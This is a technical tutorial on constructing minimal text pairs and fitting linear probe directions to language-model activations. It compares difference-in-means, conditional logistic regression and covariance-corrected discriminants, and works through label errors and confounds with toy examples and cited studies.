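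An average ratio near 1.0 can also hide a correlation between predictability and the label. If edits towards "negative" make texts less predictable and edits towards "positive" make them more predictable by the same amount, the average will still be about 1.0. Researchers should therefore compute the ratio separately for each direction of edit.

Polyjuice removes an edit if its log-probability falls more than 10 points below the original's. With natural logarithms, this keeps edits up to about 22,000 times less probable than the original. Crowdworkers judged that a native speaker had likely written 76% to 86% of Polyjuice's sentences, depending on the dataset. That's good enough for Wu and colleagues, whose annotators reject the bad sentences, but too low for training a probe on output that annotators haven't filtered.

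### Properties that should not have moved

The remaining text-level check is for changes in properties other than the target. A researcher building sentiment pairs might run classifiers for formality, topic and politeness on both texts in each pair, and count words and typos. Averages over all pairs matter more than any single pair. If negative texts are two words longer on average, no reader will notice the difference in one pair, but a probe trained on thousands of pairs can learn it.

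This check only finds differences in properties that someone thought to measure. The classifiers' scores may also depend on the target itself. A formality classifier might score angry reviews as informal because the angry reviews in its training data were informal. It would then report a difference in formality that the edit didn't cause, which could lead someone to throw away good pairs.

Even if pairs pass all of these text-level checks, finding out what a fitted direction represents requires tests on activations. These include tests of whether the direction encodes the identity of the edited words and an eigenvalue test of whether the pairs isolate one property.

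### How many pairs to read

Reading a random sample of pairs catches problems that no automatic check covers, and a short calculation gives the size of the sample. If a share $p$ of all pairs is faulty, the chance of finding no faults among $n$ random pairs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence. For 300 pairs without a fault,

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.01,$$

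so at most about 1% of the pairs are faulty. A good approximation for other sample sizes is $3/n$. Finding three faults in 300 pairs raises the limit to about 2.6%.

If a reader finds no faults in ten pairs, the fault rate could still be 26%, so an audit with about ten pairs per concept, like the one of Henry's dataset, can show that a concept's pairs are faulty but not that they are sound. The bound also holds only if the reader spots every fault. If the reader catches only four in five, the 1% limit rises to about 1.25%. Readers also judge pairs one at a time, so they can miss a small difference in length or style that occurs in all the pairs.

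### Rewriting twice

Since editors tend to make unintended changes, such as correcting typos, one can try to include the same changes in both members of a pair. Reber and colleagues developed this approach to measure how much a property such as sentiment changes the score from a reward model, which developers use to rate a chatbot's responses when training it. Comparing an original with its rewrite would include the effect of the corrected typos, so their method, RATE, rewrites the text a second time to restore the original property and compares the two rewrites.

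Applied to activations, the procedure for a positive review $x$ is to have the editor produce a negative version $x'$, then have it turn $x'$ into a positive version $x''$. With $h$ standing for the activation, the within-pair difference is

$$\Delta = h(x'') - h(x').$$

The subtraction uses only the two rewrites, and its order is reversed when the original is negative, because the first rewrite is then positive and the second negative.

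Invented numbers show the benefit. Suppose positive reviews contain one typo on average, negative reviews three, and rewritten reviews none.

| How the pairs are made | Typos in positive member minus typos in negative member |
| --- | --- |
| Unpaired originals | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Positive originals, one rewrite | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Negative originals, one rewrite | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Equal mix of the two kinds above | −1 |
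| Two rewrites | 0 − 0 = 0 |

A common way to balance a dataset is to rewrite equal numbers of positive and negative originals once. Here, this removes half of the original confound, while rewriting them twice removes all of it.

This cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the editor's side effects, which may vary at random from text to text, have the same distribution in both directions of editing. For example, the editor should correct typos equally often when writing praise and criticism. The second is additivity, meaning that a side effect changes the score by the same amount whatever the target property's value. Under these assumptions, Reber and colleagues prove that the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the property's effect and that its error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. They add that real editors may violate the assumptions,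 so the theorem shows only that the method can work.

The proof concerns a single number per text, and each entry of an activation is such a number. The result therefore also applies to the average within-pair difference in activations, if both assumptions hold for every entry. It does not cover probes fitted another way, such as by logistic regression.

Both assumptions can fail. An editor might write longer sentences when praising than when criticizing, and this difference would remain after any number of rewrites. Additivity is doubtful when side effects interact with the target. If an editor removes sarcasm, for instance, the effect on sentiment depends on whether the sarcastic text was praising or criticizing. Running the classifiers for other properties on $x'$ and $x''$ can reveal differences that the second rewrite didn't cancel.

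An original and its $x''$ have the same target property, so a consistent difference between them must come from the editor's other changes. Reber and colleagues found such a difference in a reward model's scores for chatbot responses before and after two rewrites for sentiment. This shows that relying on single rewrites is unsafe, but it doesn't show whether the side effects are the same in $x'$ and $x''$.

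The method also has drawbacks. The second rewrite must restore the property, so there are two flips to check instead of one. The probe is also trained only on rewritten texts, which creates a distribution shift if it is later used on human writing.

### When the labels are reversed

All of the above can go right and the labels can still be the wrong way round. Let $d$ be the mean within-pair difference with correct labels. If a random share $e$ of the pairs has its labels reversed, those pairs contribute $-d$ on average, and the mean becomes

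$$(1-e)\,d + e\,(-d) = (1-2e)\,d.$$

| Share of pairs reversed | Factor $1-2e$ | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.90 | Same direction, slightly shorter |
| 25% | 0.50 | Same direction, half as long |
| 50% | 0 | Only noise |
| 72% | −0.44 | Opposite direction |

A few reversed pairs do little harm, because they mainly shorten the estimated direction, and its length doesn't affect how it ranks texts. They do make the estimate less precise. If a quarter of the pairs are reversed, the signal halves while the noise from other differences between the texts stays the same, so estimating the direction equally well takes about four times as many pairs. An edit that leaves the property unchanged does half as much damage, because it contributes nothing instead of $-d$. These figures assume that reversals occur at random. If they are concentrated in one topic, the mean can also turn towards whatever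 is peculiar to that topic.

The last row of the table is a real case from Henry's dataset, for the concept of exfiltration (the unauthorized transfer of data). About 72% of the original pairs for this concept had inverted labels, which gives a factor of $1 - 2 \times 0.72 = -0.44$. A probe using this direction would give its lowest scores to texts about stolen data. Henry corrected the labels, and the current version of the paper uses 249 corrected pairs.

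A held-out test might not have revealed the error. Suppose the reversed probe ranks every pair the wrong way round and 72% of the test labels are also wrong. The probe then agrees with the labels on 72% of the pairs, so it looks mediocre but usable even though its true accuracy is zero.

Some measurements ignore a direction's sign. Henry uses the absolute value of the cosine to track how a direction rotates between layers, so a complete reversal counts as no rotation. That's reasonable for studying rotation, but such results can look normal when the labels are backwards.

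Unusually poor separation is a better warning sign. In Henry's dataset, deception was the only concept on which both difference-in-means and logistic regression did worse than usual. Difference-in-means scored 0.880 against an average of 0.965, and logistic regression scored 0.976 against 0.998. Henry suspects the labels and suggests auditing them as well. But this sign appears only when some labels are right and others wrong, because if every pair is reversed, the classes separate as well as with correct labels.

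Reading a handful of pairs would catch either case. With 72% of the labels inverted, the chance that five randomly chosen pairs all look right is $0.28^5$, or about 0.2%.

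## Fitting a direction to within-pair differences

Once a set of pairs has passed its checks, the simplest way to get a direction from it is to average the within-pair differences. A short model shows what that average contains.

### An additive model of a pair

Suppose the activations of the two members of pair $i$ are

$$h_i^{+} = c_i + \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 r_i + \varepsilon_i^{+}, \qquad h_i^{-} = c_i - \tfrac12 t - \tfrac12 r_i + \varepsilon_i^{-}.$$

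The vector $c_i$ is the context, which is everything the two texts share, such as their topic and sentence frame. The target direction $t$ is the change due to the target property, and the residue $r_i$ is whatever else the edit changes, such as "France" to "Poland". Half of $t$ and half of $r_i$ are added for one text and subtracted for the other, because anything that shifts both texts the same way belongs in $c_i$. The last term is noise. A language model produces the same activation whenever it processes the same text, so noise here means small effects of wording that follow no pattern across pairs.

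Subtracting the second activation from the first gives

$$\Delta_i = t + r_i + (\varepsilon_i^{+} - \varepsilon_i^{-}).$$

The context cancels, however large it is. Averaging over many pairs shrinks the noise towards zero, leaving $t + \bar r$, the target direction plus the average residue.

Adding more pairs doesn't shrink $\bar r$. Suppose $t$ is (2, 0) and the edits add an average residue of (0, 1). The mean difference then converges to (2, 1), whose cosine with $t$ is 0.89, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. Ten thousand more pairs made with the same edit would only make the estimate of (2, 1) more precise. It helps to vary the edit so that the residues cancel, as Marks and Tegmark did by using each country in false statements about as often as in true ones.

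The model also assumes that the target property has the same effect in every context. This assumption failed for the affirmative and negated city sentences in the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B. When the effect varies, the mean difference estimates the average effect over the contexts in the training pairs.

### The mean of differences is the difference of means

Since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms,

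$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^{+} - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h_i^{-}.$$

The right-hand side is the difference-in-means, which can be computed without knowing which texts are paired. Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that re-pairing the examples therefore leaves the direction unchanged. Suppose one entry of the activation is 12 and 10 for the two texts in one pair, and −3 and −5 for the two texts in another.

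| Pairing | Differences | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original partners | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Partners swapped | 17 and −13 | 2 |

Pairing helps through the choice of examples, because it ensures that every context occurs once in each class. The arithmetic doesn't depend on the pairing, so someone who builds good pairs and then loses the record of which text goes with which can still compute exactly the same direction.

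With unpaired examples, the two classes have different average contexts, $\bar c^{+}$ and $\bar c^{-}$, so the difference of means contains the extra term $\bar c^{+} - \bar c^{-}$. This term shrinks as the sample grows if both classes are random samples from the same source, but more data does not remove it if the classes differ in topic, as in the geography-and-medicine example. An advantage of unpaired examples is that they contain no traces of editing.

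The identity holds only if every example counts equally on both sides. Scaling each difference to the same length before averaging breaks it. Pooling the activations of all tokens in each class can also break it, because long replies then count for more than short ones.

### The gain in precision

Take one entry of the activation, and let its standard deviation be 3 across contexts and 1 for the noise. Assume that the residue is the same in every pair. Each within-pair difference contains two noise terms and no context, so for 100 pairs the standard error of the mean difference is

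$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2 + 1^2}{100}} \approx 0.14.$$

With 100 positive and 100 negative examples from unrelated contexts, every activation varies with both its context and its noise, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2 + 1^2}{100} + \frac{3^2 + 1^2}{100}} \approx 0.45.$$

With unpaired examples, the variance is ten times as large, so matching 100 pairs would take 1,000 examples of each class. In general the factor is $1 + \sigma_c^2/\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma_c$ is the spread of contexts and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ is the noise. Pairing helps little in entries that hardly depend on context.

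An error of 0.14 in each entry adds up over a whole activation. Over 4,096 entries with independent errors, the total error has a length of about 9 for the pairs and 29 for the unpaired examples. If $t$ has a length of 10, the cosine between the estimate and $t$ is about 0.74 with 100 pairs and 0.33 with the unpaired examples. With 1,000 pairs, the cosine rises to 0.96.

Estimating this precision correctly requires knowing which texts are paired. Applying the unpaired formula to paired data gives 0.45 instead of 0.14, which overstates the uncertainty about threefold.

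### Principal components of the differences

Other ways of fitting a direction do depend on the pairing. One is to take the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses an idealized case to show why this can fail. If every difference equals $t$ exactly, the mean recovers $t$, but the differences don't vary, so they have no first principal component. In the additive model, the usual first step of subtracting the mean removes $t + \bar r$. Only variation in the residue and the noise remains, so the component describes how the edits differ instead of what they have in common.

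The method can still work if the target's effect is stronger in some pairs than in others, or if one skips the subtraction of the mean. (Reversing the sign of a random half of the differences is roughly equivalent, because it brings their mean close to zero.) The component is then the unit vector $u$ with the largest average of $(u \cdot \Delta_i)^2$, which equals

$$(u \cdot \bar\Delta)^2 + \text{the variance of the differences along } u.$$

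If the mean difference $\bar\Delta$ has length 2, its direction scores 4 plus the variance along it. With the noise from the precision example, that variance is 2, so the score is 6. A residue with a standard deviation of 3 in some other direction scores at least 9, so the method selects that direction instead. Even when the method finds the right line, its sign is arbitrary, and labels are needed to determine which end is positive.

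Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth, in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They added each fitted direction to the activations at layer 13, a technique called steering, and measured how often the model then chose the answer that showed the behaviour. The mean difference did best on all seven behaviours, averaging 75%, compared with 53% for the principal component of the differences and 57% for a classifier's weights.

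The plot of activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, is more relevant to probes than the steering results, which don't directly measure how well a direction detects a property. In the plot, the mean difference and the classifier both separated the two classes, but the principal component didn't, because the classes differed along a line almost perpendicular to it.

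Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closest to their positive partners, measured by average squared distance. This follows because the mean of a set of vectors minimizes the average squared distance to them. The mean difference isn't necessarily the best direction for telling the classes apart, and correcting for how activations covary often gives a better one.

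### Conditional logistic regression

An ordinary logistic regression gives an activation $h$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ of being positive, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Now replace the common constant $b$ with a separate constant $b_i$ for each pair, to absorb whatever the context adds to the score. Given that exactly one member of the pair is positive, the probability that it is $h_i^{+}$ is

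$$\frac{e^{w \cdot h_i^{+} + b_i}}{e^{w \cdot h_i^{+} + b_i} + e^{w \cdot h_i^{-} + b_i}} = \sigma(w \cdot \Delta_i).$$

The constants cancel, so fitting $w$ amounts to logistic regression without an intercept on the differences. Statisticians call this conditional logistic regression. It is a standard method in epidemiology for matched pairs, such as a patient and a healthy person of the same age and sex.

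The intercept must be omitted because every difference has the same label. With an intercept, the fit could label all the differences correctly by making $b$ large and leaving $w$ at zero. Another solution is to enter each difference a second time with its sign and label reversed, as Kirin did, provided both copies stay on the same side of the train/test split.

The fit minimizes

$$\sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-w \cdot \Delta_i}\right).$$

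Each pair pulls $w$ towards its own $\Delta_i$ with a weight of $1 - \sigma(w \cdot \Delta_i)$, so pairs that $w$ already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. With a few hundred pairs and thousands of entries in $w$, some $w$ will almost always rank every pair correctly, and the loss then keeps falling as $w$ gets longer. A penalty on the length of $w$ stops this growth.

The strength of the penalty also affects the direction. A very strong penalty keeps $w$ near zero, where every pair has a weight of about ½ and $w$ is parallel to the mean difference. A weaker penalty lets the hardest pairs turn $w$ away from the mean difference. Im and Li describe a similar effect in a classifier trained on single activations. Its first training step from zero points close to the ideal direction, but later steps can move the classifier well away from it, especially with few examples.

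Conditional logistic regression removes context but not residue. It can rely on residue even more than the mean difference does, because it gives more weight to features that change the same way in every pair. If every edit inserts "not", the activations may reflect that word more consistently than they reflect the change in truth.

### Families and concatenated activations

Some designs, such as Sion's families of 16, have more than two versions of a text. One can then subtract the family's mean activation from each member's activation and fit an ordinary classifier to the results. In a pair, the mean is halfway between the two activations, so subtracting it leaves $+\tfrac12\Delta_i$ and $-\tfrac12\Delta_i$, which are the mirrored differences at half their length.

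In a larger family, subtracting the family mean removes the shared context and keeps every version. But the mean also includes part of the target when the family has unequal numbers of positives and negatives. Without residue and noise, a family of three positives and one negative has a mean of $c + \tfrac14 t$, which puts the positives at $+\tfrac14 t$ and the negative at $-\tfrac34 t$. The gap is still $t$, but a positive's position now depends on its family's class balance, so balanced families are safer.

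Another option is to join the two activations into one long input and train a classifier to predict which half is the positive member. With weights $u$ for the first half and $v$ for the second, a linear classifier computes

$$u \cdot h_1 + v \cdot h_2 = \tfrac12 (u - v) \cdot (h_1 - h_2) + \tfrac12 (u + v) \cdot (h_1 + h_2).$$

If the order is random, the sum $h_1 + h_2$ contains no information about which member came first. Concatenation therefore doubles the number of weights without helping a linear probe, and the extra weights make the training pairs easier to memorize. Training on both orders of every pair, with a penalty on the weights, makes $v$ equal to $-u$, so the method again fits a direction to differences. Only a nonlinear classifier can benefit from having both activations.

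### Matching texts that nobody wrote as pairs

Researchers can also look for partners in unpaired data, as Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) do in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*. For each token's activation in the positive texts, they find the negative activation with the highest cosine similarity in the same batch and subtract it. An activation holds information about both its token and the surrounding text, so subtracting a close match should leave mainly the difference in context. Several positive activations can share a partner, but searching batch by batch keeps a few negative activations from being matched to nearly all of them.

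If each positive activation is paired with a different negative and none is left over, the mean of the within-pair differences is the ordinary difference-in-means, by the earlier identity. Matching changes this mean only by reusing some negatives and omitting others, which can make the average contexts of the two classes more similar.

The method has two weaknesses when used to train a probe. The search compares whole activations, so it also favours partners that are alike in the target property, which makes the measured difference too small. It also can't find a partner that the data don't contain. In one comparison, Hiramatsu and colleagues used answers to biomedical questions and replies to general instructions, where many medical sentences will have no close counterpart.

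One study trained a sparse autoencoder on the within-pair differences instead of fitting a probe to them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks vectors down into a few recurring components. The difference between unsafe and safe replies contained components related to refusal, and removing these from the difference-in-means direction changed the model's behaviour under steering. This is good evidence that a single mean difference can combine several properties.

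### The price of subtracting the context

In use, a probe usually has to score a single text without its partner. Fitting to differences doesn't give a threshold for that score, because the constant $b$ cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. One can set the threshold halfway between the average scores of the positive and negative training texts, but that midpoint depends on the average context of those texts, so a threshold from film reviews may be wrong for emails.

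Context also makes the scores noisier, and this is harder to fix. For the entry in the precision example, with $t = 2$ and normally distributed context and noise, the difference between the scores in a pair averages 2 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the positive member scores higher 92% of the time. For a positive and a negative text from unrelated contexts, the difference still averages 2, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{20}$, so the positive text scores higher only 67% of the time, an AUROC of 0.67. More training pairs can't close this gap, because the variation comes from the texts being scored and would remain even if the direction were exact. Wang and colleagues' probe for Dutch grammaticality did worse across pairs than within them, which fits this pattern.

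Other entries of the activation may encode the context but not the target, and a probe could subtract them to reduce how much its scores vary with context. Context is the same within a pair, so the differences contain no information about which entries these are. The original activations do contain this information, which is one reason to keep them after computing the differences.

### Defining a concept by its pairs

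The additive model takes for granted that the target property has a single direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) turn this assumption into a definition in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. For them, a concept is anything that can change in isolation, such as the gender of the person a word refers to, and word pairs like "man"/"woman" and "king"/"queen" specify it. A language model has an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every word $y$, and it assigns that word a probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \gamma(y)}$, where $\lambda$ is the final activation for the preceding text. A vector $g$ represents the concept if every word pair $(y_0, y_1)$ satisfies

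$$\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0) = k\,g \quad \text{for some } k > 0.$$

The differences may vary in length but must all point the same way.

A probe follows directly from this. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" and taking the logarithm gives

$$\lambda \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = k\,\lambda \cdot g,$$

so the dot product of $\lambda$ and $g$ measures how far the model favours "queen" over "king". If French texts were more often about men, a probe trained on text could learn to treat French as a sign of maleness. The direction $g$ avoids this because it comes from word pairs that share a language.

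Park and colleagues give a parallel definition for pairs of texts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text must make the target concept more likely in the next word. For any given value of the target, it must also leave the probabilities of all other independently variable concepts unchanged. A vector represents the concept if the differences between the final activations of all such pairs point along it. This is a very strict kind of minimal pair, because the texts can't differ in any other way that affects the next word, and Park and colleagues concede that such pairs are hard to find.

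Park and colleagues tested word pairs for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B. For each pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked whether that pair's own difference aligned with it. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the differences aligned substantially better than those between random words. The direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs also separated unpaired passages from the French and Spanish Wikipedias.

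This definition covers only some uses of probes. It concerns final activations and output vectors, whereas most probes read intermediate layers. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) argues that truthfulness doesn't correspond to any particular pair of words, and that one word pair can fit several concepts. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that the definition doesn't extend naturally to features with no obvious opposite, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

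Park and colleagues also show that the angles between directions are partly arbitrary. Stretching the space of output vectors and making the opposite adjustment to the final activations can change these angles without changing any of the model's predictions, although parallel differences stay parallel. The paper therefore measures angles in a rescaled space where concepts that can vary independently are close to perpendicular.

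Ordinary cosines also predict the effects of steering poorly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that similarity between directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how steering one behaviour affected others.

### How parallel real differences are

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this for grammar in *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*. They ran 150,000 pairs from BLiMP and its Chinese and Russian counterparts through 104 models and computed cosines between within-pair differences. In English and Chinese, differences from the same narrow phenomenon, such as one type of agreement error, were much more alike than differences from separate phenomena. This gap roughly halved with each step to a broader grammatical category. If grammaticality has a common direction, it accounts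 for only a small part of most differences.

The similarity almost vanished across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average cosine between English and Chinese differences was below 0.05, even for matching categories. Zhou and colleagues point out that each of the three English categories they compared was most similar to its Chinese counterpart. But for words like "ever", which need a negation or something similar nearby, the cosine with the counterpart was only 0.00003 higher than the next highest.

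The differences from two minimal pairs can have a high cosine similarity because both pairs change the same word. Zhou and colleagues give an example of high similarity that compares "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her" with "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her". The sentences differ in meaning, but both pairs replace "her" with "herself". Zhou and colleagues argue that subtraction cancels everything except the grammatical phenomenon, but it doesn't cancel the change of word, which could produce much of the similarity by itself.

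Braun studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using contrast pairs that end in opposite answers, and compared each pair's activation difference with the mean difference for that behaviour. For the behaviours that steering changed most effectively, the individual differences lined up well with the mean. For the least steerable behaviours, the differences were scattered, and some were at right angles to the mean.

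Differences usually have higher cosines with their mean than with each other. For a large set of equally long differences whose average cosine with each other is $\rho$, the average cosine with the mean is about $\sqrt{\rho}$, so an average of 0.25 between differences corresponds to about 0.5 with the mean. Small sets inflate the cosine with the mean further, because each difference is part of the mean. For example, ten equally long differences at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean. Park and colleagues avoided this inflation by leaving the pair they were testing out of the mean.

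For most behaviours, Braun found that the mean of 100 differences had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the mean of all 500. The 100 were part of the 500, which raises the similarity somewhat. A stable mean shows only that the estimate has settled on $t + \bar r$, not how large $\bar r$ is.

The direction of the mean difference depended heavily on the prompt format. Braun built pairs for the same behaviours in seven formats, and the resulting directions had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. In the formats that used an instruction to encourage or discourage the behaviour, without an answer at the end, the mean of ten differences usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the full mean. One possible reason is that the instructions are specific to the behaviour rather than the question, so the same wording can recur across pairs. This shared wording difference can make the within-pair differences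 parallel even if the target property contributes nothing to them.

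## Why difference-in-means and logistic regression find different directions

Difference-in-means and logistic regression usually give different directions, even on the same clean pairs. The mean difference points from the average activation of one class to that of the other, while logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes. The two directions match only in special cases, such as when the activations within each class vary equally in every direction.

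### The step between the classes and the best divider

Let $\delta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$ be the difference-in-means, which for pairs equals the mean within-pair difference. Adding $\delta$ to every negative activation moves their mean onto the positive mean, however widely the activations are spread around their means.

For a probe, the spread matters. With weights $w$, the average scores of the two classes differ by $w \cdot \delta$. The scores within each class have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records the variance of each entry of the activation and how strongly every two entries vary together. If both classes have the same $\Sigma$, the best probe maximizes the squared gap relative to the variance:

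$$\frac{(w \cdot \delta)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto \delta$, and therefore

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

This method is called linear discriminant analysis, and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ is the covariance correction. If the entries are uncorrelated, the correction divides each entry of $\delta$ by its variance.

Logistic regression leads to the same vector when the activations in each class are normally distributed with covariance $\Sigma$. The log-odds that an activation $x$ is positive are then $\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ plus a constant, which is the form that logistic regression fits. Marks and Tegmark prove that the two directions agree for such data in the limit of infinitely many examples. With real data they agree only roughly. For instance, if some direction separates the training examples perfectly, an unpenalized logistic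 regression tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes, which depends on the few examples nearest the boundary.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries and the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so $\delta = (2, 0)$. Within each class, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The second entry alone contains no information about the class, but the discriminant still uses it:

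$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

When the first entry is unusually high for its class, the second usually is too. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry cancels much of this shared variation. The gap between the classes stays at 2, but the standard deviation of the score falls from 1 to 0.6. If the entries are normally distributed and the threshold is zero, accuracy rises from 84% with the mean-difference direction to 95%.

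That gain depends on the correlation. If the correlation in the test data is $\rho$, the variance of the discriminant's score is $1.64 - 1.6\rho$. The mean difference uses only the first entry, so the correlation doesn't affect it.

| Correlation in the test data | Mean difference (1, 0) | Discriminant (1, −0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8, as in training | 84% | 95% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 84% |
| 0 | 84% | 78% |
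| −0.8 | 84% | 72% |

In an extreme case, the correlation changes sign between training and test. Suppose topic moves activations along (1, 1) and writing style moves them along (1, −1), and neither is related to the label. If the training texts vary mainly in topic, the correlation is positive and the discriminant cancels out topic, which makes it sensitive to style. It then does badly on test texts that vary mainly in style, where the correlation is negative.

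Marks and Tegmark use the same geometry to argue against reading a logistic regression's weights as the truth direction. If another feature varies independently of truth but its direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to avoid interference from that feature. The tilted weights make a better probe, but they no longer match the truth direction.

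### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign of where the relevant activity was. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this inference can be badly wrong. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract the second sensor from the first, which gives both sensors equally large weights even though the second records no brain signal. In another example, the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one.

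They distinguish a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal, from a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. For a single filter $w$, the pattern is

$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. In the two-dimensional example with equally large classes, the gap between the class means adds 1 to the variance of the first entry, so

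$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The pattern of the discriminant therefore points in the same direction as the mean difference. This holds exactly for linear discriminant analysis but only approximately for logistic regression or a penalized fit.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion from classifier weights to patterns on simulated 64-channel recordings with a weak signal and a much stronger distractor. The weights' correlation with the true pattern was only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty, and rose to 0.96 to 0.99 after conversion. The covariance of each channel with the label, which is proportional to the difference between the class means, matched the true pattern equally well and required no classifier.

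The distinction also matters when deleting a property from activations. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Belrose and others that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if two classes have equal means. Removing the component along $\delta$ makes the means equal, so it removes everything a linear probe could use. Removing the component along the discriminant leaves the means unequal, and in the two-dimensional example, a score along (0.8, 1) still separates the classes with 68% accuracy.

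### When the class means differ in a confound

So far, the class means have differed only in the target property. If they also differ in a confound, the mean difference includes all of that difference, and the covariance correction can sometimes remove most of it.

In the toy model of geography and medicine, $\delta$ was (1.6, 0.5), with topic in the first entry and truth in the second. It was 90% accurate on the training mix of topics and 10% accurate on the reversed mix. The discriminant divides each entry of $\delta$ by its variance within each class. The topic entry has a variance of 0.36 because one statement in ten breaks the pattern. If the truth entry has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its variance is 0.01. The division then gives about (4.4, 50), which makes the truth entry the larger one. This direction is 99% accurate on the training mix and 95% accurate on the reversed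 mix. If every statement followed the pattern, topic would not vary within the classes, and with equal noise in both entries, dividing by the variances would leave the direction unchanged.

With minimal pairs, the correction can move the direction further from the truth direction because, like conditional logistic regression, it gives more weight to differences unrelated to truth that are the same in every pair. Suppose truth shifts one entry by 2 with a standard deviation of 1, while inserting "not" shifts another by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The mean difference is (2, 1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the truth direction. The corrected direction is (2, 25), which has a cosine of 0.08 and almost entirely detects the word "not".

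A confound that correlates only weakly with the label can still distort the mean difference if it has a large effect on activations. Haufe and colleagues describe the same problem in brain recordings, where a large artefact with a slight correlation to the label can dominate the pattern. They point out that this result is technically correct, because the artefact does differ between the classes, even though it isn't what the researcher was looking for.

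### Choosing a covariance for pairs

A set of pairs gives two covariance matrices, which can lead to different probes. One describes how the original activations vary within each class, and the other describes how the differences between paired activations vary.

The entry in the earlier example had a target effect of 2, a context with a standard deviation of 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its AUROC was 0.67 for a positive and a negative text from unrelated contexts. Suppose a second entry contains the same context and its own noise but nothing about the target. In the original activations, each entry then has a within-class variance of 10 and the two have a covariance of 9, so the corrected direction is proportional to (1, −0.9). This direction subtracts most of the context, which raises the AUROC to 0.85.

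In the differences, the shared context cancels and the two entries are uncorrelated. Correcting for the covariance of the differences therefore leaves the direction at (1, 0), and conditional logistic regression gives the same direction. This is the right direction for ranking the two members of a pair. It ranks 92% of pairs correctly, while (1, −0.9) ranks only 85% correctly because the second entry of the difference adds only noise. For a probe that will score single texts, the correction should use the covariance of the original activations.

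Either matrix is hard to estimate. With 4,096 entries in an activation and a few hundred pairs, the estimated covariance has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant $\lambda$ to each variance, which gives the direction

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, this direction turns towards the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, $\lambda = 1$ gives (1, −0.4), with an accuracy of 92% at the training correlation and 77% at the reversed one. The constant therefore also offers some protection if the correlations change.

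### The mass-mean probe on LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark called the use of $\delta$ as a probe "mass-mean probing". They applied the covariance correction only when the test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences, and used plain $\delta$ otherwise. Their 2023 results cover only LLaMA-2 models, but they shaped later comparisons.

On other datasets, plain $\delta$ was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter one. In the two larger models, the probes Marks and Tegmark trained on sentences with "larger" and "smaller" labelled more than 95% of the Spanish-word sentences correctly with either method. The correction's gain within one dataset evidently didn't give logistic regression an advantage on other datasets in these larger models.

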